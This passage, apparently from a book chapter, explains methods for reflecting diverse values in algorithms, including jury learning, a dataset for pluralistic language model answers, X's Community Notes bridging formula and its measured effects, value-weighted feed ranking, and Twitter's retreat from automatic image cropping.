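*Jury Learning*, by Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), describes a system in which the operator has to specify whose judgement counts. Their example is a filter for toxic comments, for which they used 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people from a pool of 17,280. When the researchers reduced the ratings to "toxic" or "not toxic", raters disagreed 35.9 percent of the time. An ordinary filter trained on the majority label would hide that disagreement.

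Jury learning works in four steps:

1. A model learns to predict how each rater would score any new comment, using the rater's earlier scores and demographic details.
2. The operator describes who should fill each of twelve seats, for instance three Black women and two conservatives.
3. The software draws many juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's score and averages the scores within each jury.
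4. It takes the median of those averages as the verdict.

The operator can also see how many juries would have decided differently and the smallest change in jury seats that would reverse the verdict.

The predictions were off by an average of 0.61 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. A version given raters' demographic groups but not their identities was off by 0.81. Using people's own records therefore made the predictions considerably more accurate than using only their race, gender and politics. The improvement was largest for Black raters, for whom the standard classifier did worst, with the average error falling from 1.12 to 0.65.

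Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries for an imaginary platform's filter, and could analyse 16 of the juries. The proportion of non-white jurors was 2.9 times that in the original dataset, and the proportion of non-binary jurors was 31.5 times as high. Using these juries changed 14 percent of the filter's decisions, though not necessarily for the better. A moderator who wanted a lenient filter could pick lenient jurors.

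The advantage is that other people can see the choice and object to it. In Dallas, a city official could give half the jury seats to people who have received a notice and check whether a discoloured chimney still counts as blight. The city would first need ratings from enough of these people. It would also be relying on predictions of their opinions, and a predicted juror can't ask a question or change her mind after hearing from the homeowner.

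### When all the answers are alike

Raters can't show a preference for a kind of answer they never see. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models give people a wide enough range of answers to choose from. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel recommendations, and picked the best of four answers to each. The researchers chose three of the answers to differ in values. For example, one might lean traditional, one secular and one neither way. The fourth was the default answer of a model made by Meta.

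In all five countries, people's average choices centred on the balanced answers, but a substantial share leaned clearly in each direction. A model with one setting per country would miss much of this variation.

The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 leading models. In English, almost all the models' answers favoured secular values and self-expression over tradition and security. The range of these answers covered only 41 percent of the people's preference scores. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly. In Hindi, some shifted towards tradition and security.

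It is hard to collect data on what people want when models rarely offer some kinds of answer. When a model wrote four separate answers to a request, the set included a traditional one only 15 percent of the time on average. Zhang and colleagues raised this to 60 percent by asking for all four at once and telling the model to make them "represent diverse values". Models trained on the more varied answers also learned to follow a chosen value much better, although the judge was another AI model.

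The researchers used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. For each of 2,582 requests, at least ten people judged the same answers, so developers can see how much people disagree.

### Bridging: approval from both sides

Some systems have to show everyone the same thing. Community Notes, a feature of X, adds a short correction or explanation beneath a misleading post. Volunteers write the notes, and other volunteers rate them as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). In the early version, called Birdwatch, a note needed at least 84 percent helpful ratings to be published, so a large group with one political outlook could publish any note it liked.

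Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the rule with which Twitter replaced this vote. It is an example of bridging, which means favouring things that people who usually disagree both approve of. The software predicts each rating like this:

predicted rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

Here μ is the overall mean, i(rater) is how generous the rater is, and i(note) is how helpful the note is apart from its viewpoint. The two f's place the rater and the note on a single line of viewpoints. If both are on the same side, their product is positive and the predicted rating goes up. The software works out these positions from who has agreed with whom, without being told anyone's politics.

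An algorithm adjusts all these numbers to fit the recorded ratings, with a penalty for large values that is five times heavier on the i's than on the f's. As a result, the f's account for approval wherever shared viewpoint can explain it, and i(note) rises mainly for the approval that is left over. A note needs an i(note) of at least 0.40 to appear.

Suppose ten people rate a note. Each has a viewpoint of +1 or −1, and for each of them μ and i(rater) add up to 0.4. With those numbers held fixed, the penalties from 2022 give these results:

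| Ratings | i(note) | f(note) | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five from each side, all helpful | 0.59 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Five from each side, all helpful but one | 0.49 | 0.10 | Yes |
| Ten from the +1 side, all helpful | 0.10 | 0.50 | No |
| Five from each side, helpful from +1 and not helpful from −1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | No |

The note with nine helpful ratings out of ten appears, while a note with ten out of ten, all from one side, doesn't. The last two rows also have the same result. Until someone from the −1 side rates the third note, the formula predicts that they would reject it.

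X's current system requires more ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that the penalty now has the same effect as about nine extra ratings that contribute nothing. With that penalty, the first note in the table would score only 0.32 and would need 18 equally favourable ratings to pass.

### What the notes achieve

Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested the rule on thousands of its users. In a December 2021 survey, people who saw a note chosen by bridging were 41 percent less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22 percent for notes chosen by the old vote. Republicans found the bridging notes more helpful than the alternatives by about ten percentage points, and Democrats by about three. In a separate experiment on the site, people who saw notes were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or repost the annotated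 posts.

The effect on a post's total audience is much smaller. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) estimates that in the 48 hours after a note appeared, a post gained 13.5 percent fewer new views than it otherwise would have. The reduction in total views was 5.5 percent, because most viewers had seen the post before the note appeared.

According to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), half of the posts that received a helpful note waited more than 15.3 hours for it. The typical successful note passed 6.2 hours after its author submitted it, so much of the wait was for someone to write the note.

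Corrected users also do not seem to post misleading content less often afterward. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found that other users reposted the corrected accounts' new posts less in the first week, but it found no reliable change over four weeks.

Most notes never appear. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that X displayed 10.0 percent of 437,396 notes, and that 30.2 percent of the displayed notes later disappeared as more ratings came in. Meta, which adopted X's approach in 2025, has published 6 percent of proposed notes, according to Laprevotte.

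Notes go unpublished partly because raters disagree and partly because too few people rate them. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that had passed every other main test and found that about a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. The shortage is getting worse. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that between late 2025 and early 2026 the number of submitted notes grew 1.59 times, while ratings per note fell by 35 percent. X has allowed AI systems to write notes since July 2025, but people still have to rate them.

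Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once it has stronger support, on eight measures, than several notes that X has already published. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule would have published 35,945 that X did not. Independent raters thought these were about as good as the notes that only X's rule published. So X could show more notes while still requiring support from both sides.

### When there is no common ground

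A bridging system has no note to show when none has support from both sides. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) cites research suggesting that more polarizing posts are less likely to get a note that both sides support. A true note can fail to win that support because one side dislikes what it implies.

Placing viewpoints on a single line can also hide agreement. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second line of disagreement, largely independent of left and right. They interpret it as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Two conservatives may differ sharply on whether to believe a health agency. If both find the same note helpful, they agree despite that difference, but X's model places them at the same point and gives the note no credit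 for bridging it.

Andreou and Sirivianos looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided people politically. X had published 71.5 percent of those that were also neutral on the second line, but only 11.7 percent of those furthest from neutral. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. The researchers leave open whether X should publish them, because adding a second line could also mean requiring agreement across it.

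Small languages have a different problem in finding enough raters. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of participation across languages, found that in 42 of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes, no note reached helpful status. Most of the gap between languages disappeared when Andreou and Sirivianos compared notes with similar numbers of ratings. Only Hindi notes stayed below the global publication rate of 10.85 percent.

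Bridging would have the same limit when applied to yards as the consensus formula behind the public's constitution for Claude, and would leave the dispute over mowing unresolved. A city that used bridging should not conclude from the lack of a mowing rule that residents don't care about mowing.

### Feeds ranked by chosen values

People can read different feeds without getting in one another's way, so a platform could let each user set the standard. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built a tool that does this for X. It uses 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including tradition, caring, achievement and pleasure. A language model scores how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 6, and the user gives each value a weight from −1 to 1:

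post's score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

If a user gives tradition a weight of 1 and novelty a weight of −0.5, a post that scores 3 for tradition and 4 for novelty gets 3 − 2 = 1 point. X's formula has the same form, but here the user chooses the weights, and they apply to what a post expresses rather than how people may react to it.

In the first experiment, in March 2025, 141 American users filled in a questionnaire about their values. The researchers collected posts from each person's feed and ranked them by one value that person held strongly. They showed the top twenty next to the top twenty in X's order, without labels, and asked which feed contained more of that value. People chose correctly in 76.1 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. Accuracy was 89.7 percent for caring but no better than chance for avoiding upsetting others (47.1 percent).

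In July 2025, another 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders, then tried to pick out their own feed from fresh posts. They succeeded in 63.4 percent of trials. The rate was 72.6 percent for those who had moved one slider and 61.5 percent for those who had moved several. Some participants with all 19 sliders complained of too many options, while others with only a few disliked the limit.

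These tests measure recognition, so they establish that the sliders work roughly as labeled. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues did not measure whether people liked the new feeds better or would still want them after a month. Their tool reordered only posts that X had already picked for each user. Even so, the new order barely correlated with X's, which suggests that X's ranking is a poor substitute for asking people about their values.

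### The controls that platforms offer

Some smaller networks already let users choose between standards. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues point to Mastodon, where people join servers with different moderation policies, and Bluesky, where they can subscribe to different ranking algorithms. Third-party tools such as Skyfeed and Graze let Bluesky users build their own feeds.

The largest platforms offer narrower controls. X has a tab for posts from accounts the user follows, and TikTok has sliders for broad topics such as sport and travel. European Union law requires the largest platforms to provide at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user.

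Companies publish little about how many people use these controls. Low use would be hard to interpret anyway, because people may be content with their feed, unaware of the settings, or convinced that they don't work. The last belief has some basis. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), a Mozilla study of more than 20,000 YouTube users, found that pressing "Not interested" prevented only about 11 percent of unwanted recommendations, while "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 percent.

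### Twitter gives up cropping

A company can also stop making a choice for its users. Twitter used to crop large photographs automatically to fit its feed. Its software, trained on records of where people look, predicted which point in a picture would catch the eye and cropped around it. In September 2020, users posted tall pictures with a Black face at one end and a white face at the other, and found that the preview often showed the white one.

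Three of the company's researchers, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, tested the software on pairs of portraits and reported the results in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021). The software's choices differed from an even split by 8 percent in favour of women over men and by 4 percent in favour of white people over Black people. The researchers pointed out that the software always kept the single highest-scoring point, so a tiny difference in score could remove a person from the preview.

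In May 2021, Twitter began showing photographs with standard proportions in full on its phone apps and letting people preview a picture before posting it, instead of retraining the software to narrow these gaps. Rumman Chowdhury, who led the company's work on machine learning ethics, concluded that how to crop a picture is "a decision best made by people".

That August, Twitter invited outsiders to look for further bias in the old software. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, altered computer-generated faces and found that the software tended to score them higher when they looked slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned. A retrained version that treated race and gender evenly might still have done this, and nobody at Twitter had set out to test for it.

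Returning the choice had little downside in this case, because one person's crop doesn't affect anyone else's picture and viewers lost only some screen space.

### The costs of separate standards

People who can choose still start from a default, and many will never change it. A garden design tool with fifty styles has to put one of them first. Companies can also make a choice hard to keep, which makes it a weaker check on the company's own standard. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram make a feed not based on profiling their lasting setting, because the apps kept returning them to the recommended one.

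Separate standards may also isolate people. When Milli and colleagues reordered feeds by users' stated preferences, for example, the feeds contained fewer posts from political opponents. Garden design tools could have a similar but milder effect. Nassauer found that people like unusual yards more when their neighbours have them, so a tool that shows each household only designs that match its existing taste gives that taste little chance to change. Showing a few designs outside the user's usual style would help, though the user would dislike some of them.

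Serving people differently requires information about them. Jury learning requires each rater's race, gender and politics, and a record of someone's 19 value weights could reveal a lot about her religion and how she votes. Asking is usually better than guessing, as Bold Glamour's mistakes about gender show, but people have to trust the company with their answers. A tool can often avoid the problem by asking about the task. Before drawing a yard, for example, it can ask whether the owner likes tall grass, which her nationality would be a poor way to predict.

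Personalization can't settle what to plant on a grass strip that a whole street shares. Bridging suits shared things better because it selects options that both sides accept. If no option qualifies, the existing rule stays in force, which usually favours one side. Dallas's 12-inch limit would probably stay if changing it required support from both lawn and meadow households, and would probably go if keeping it required the same support. The formula can't determine which question to put to residents, so the council would have to decide.
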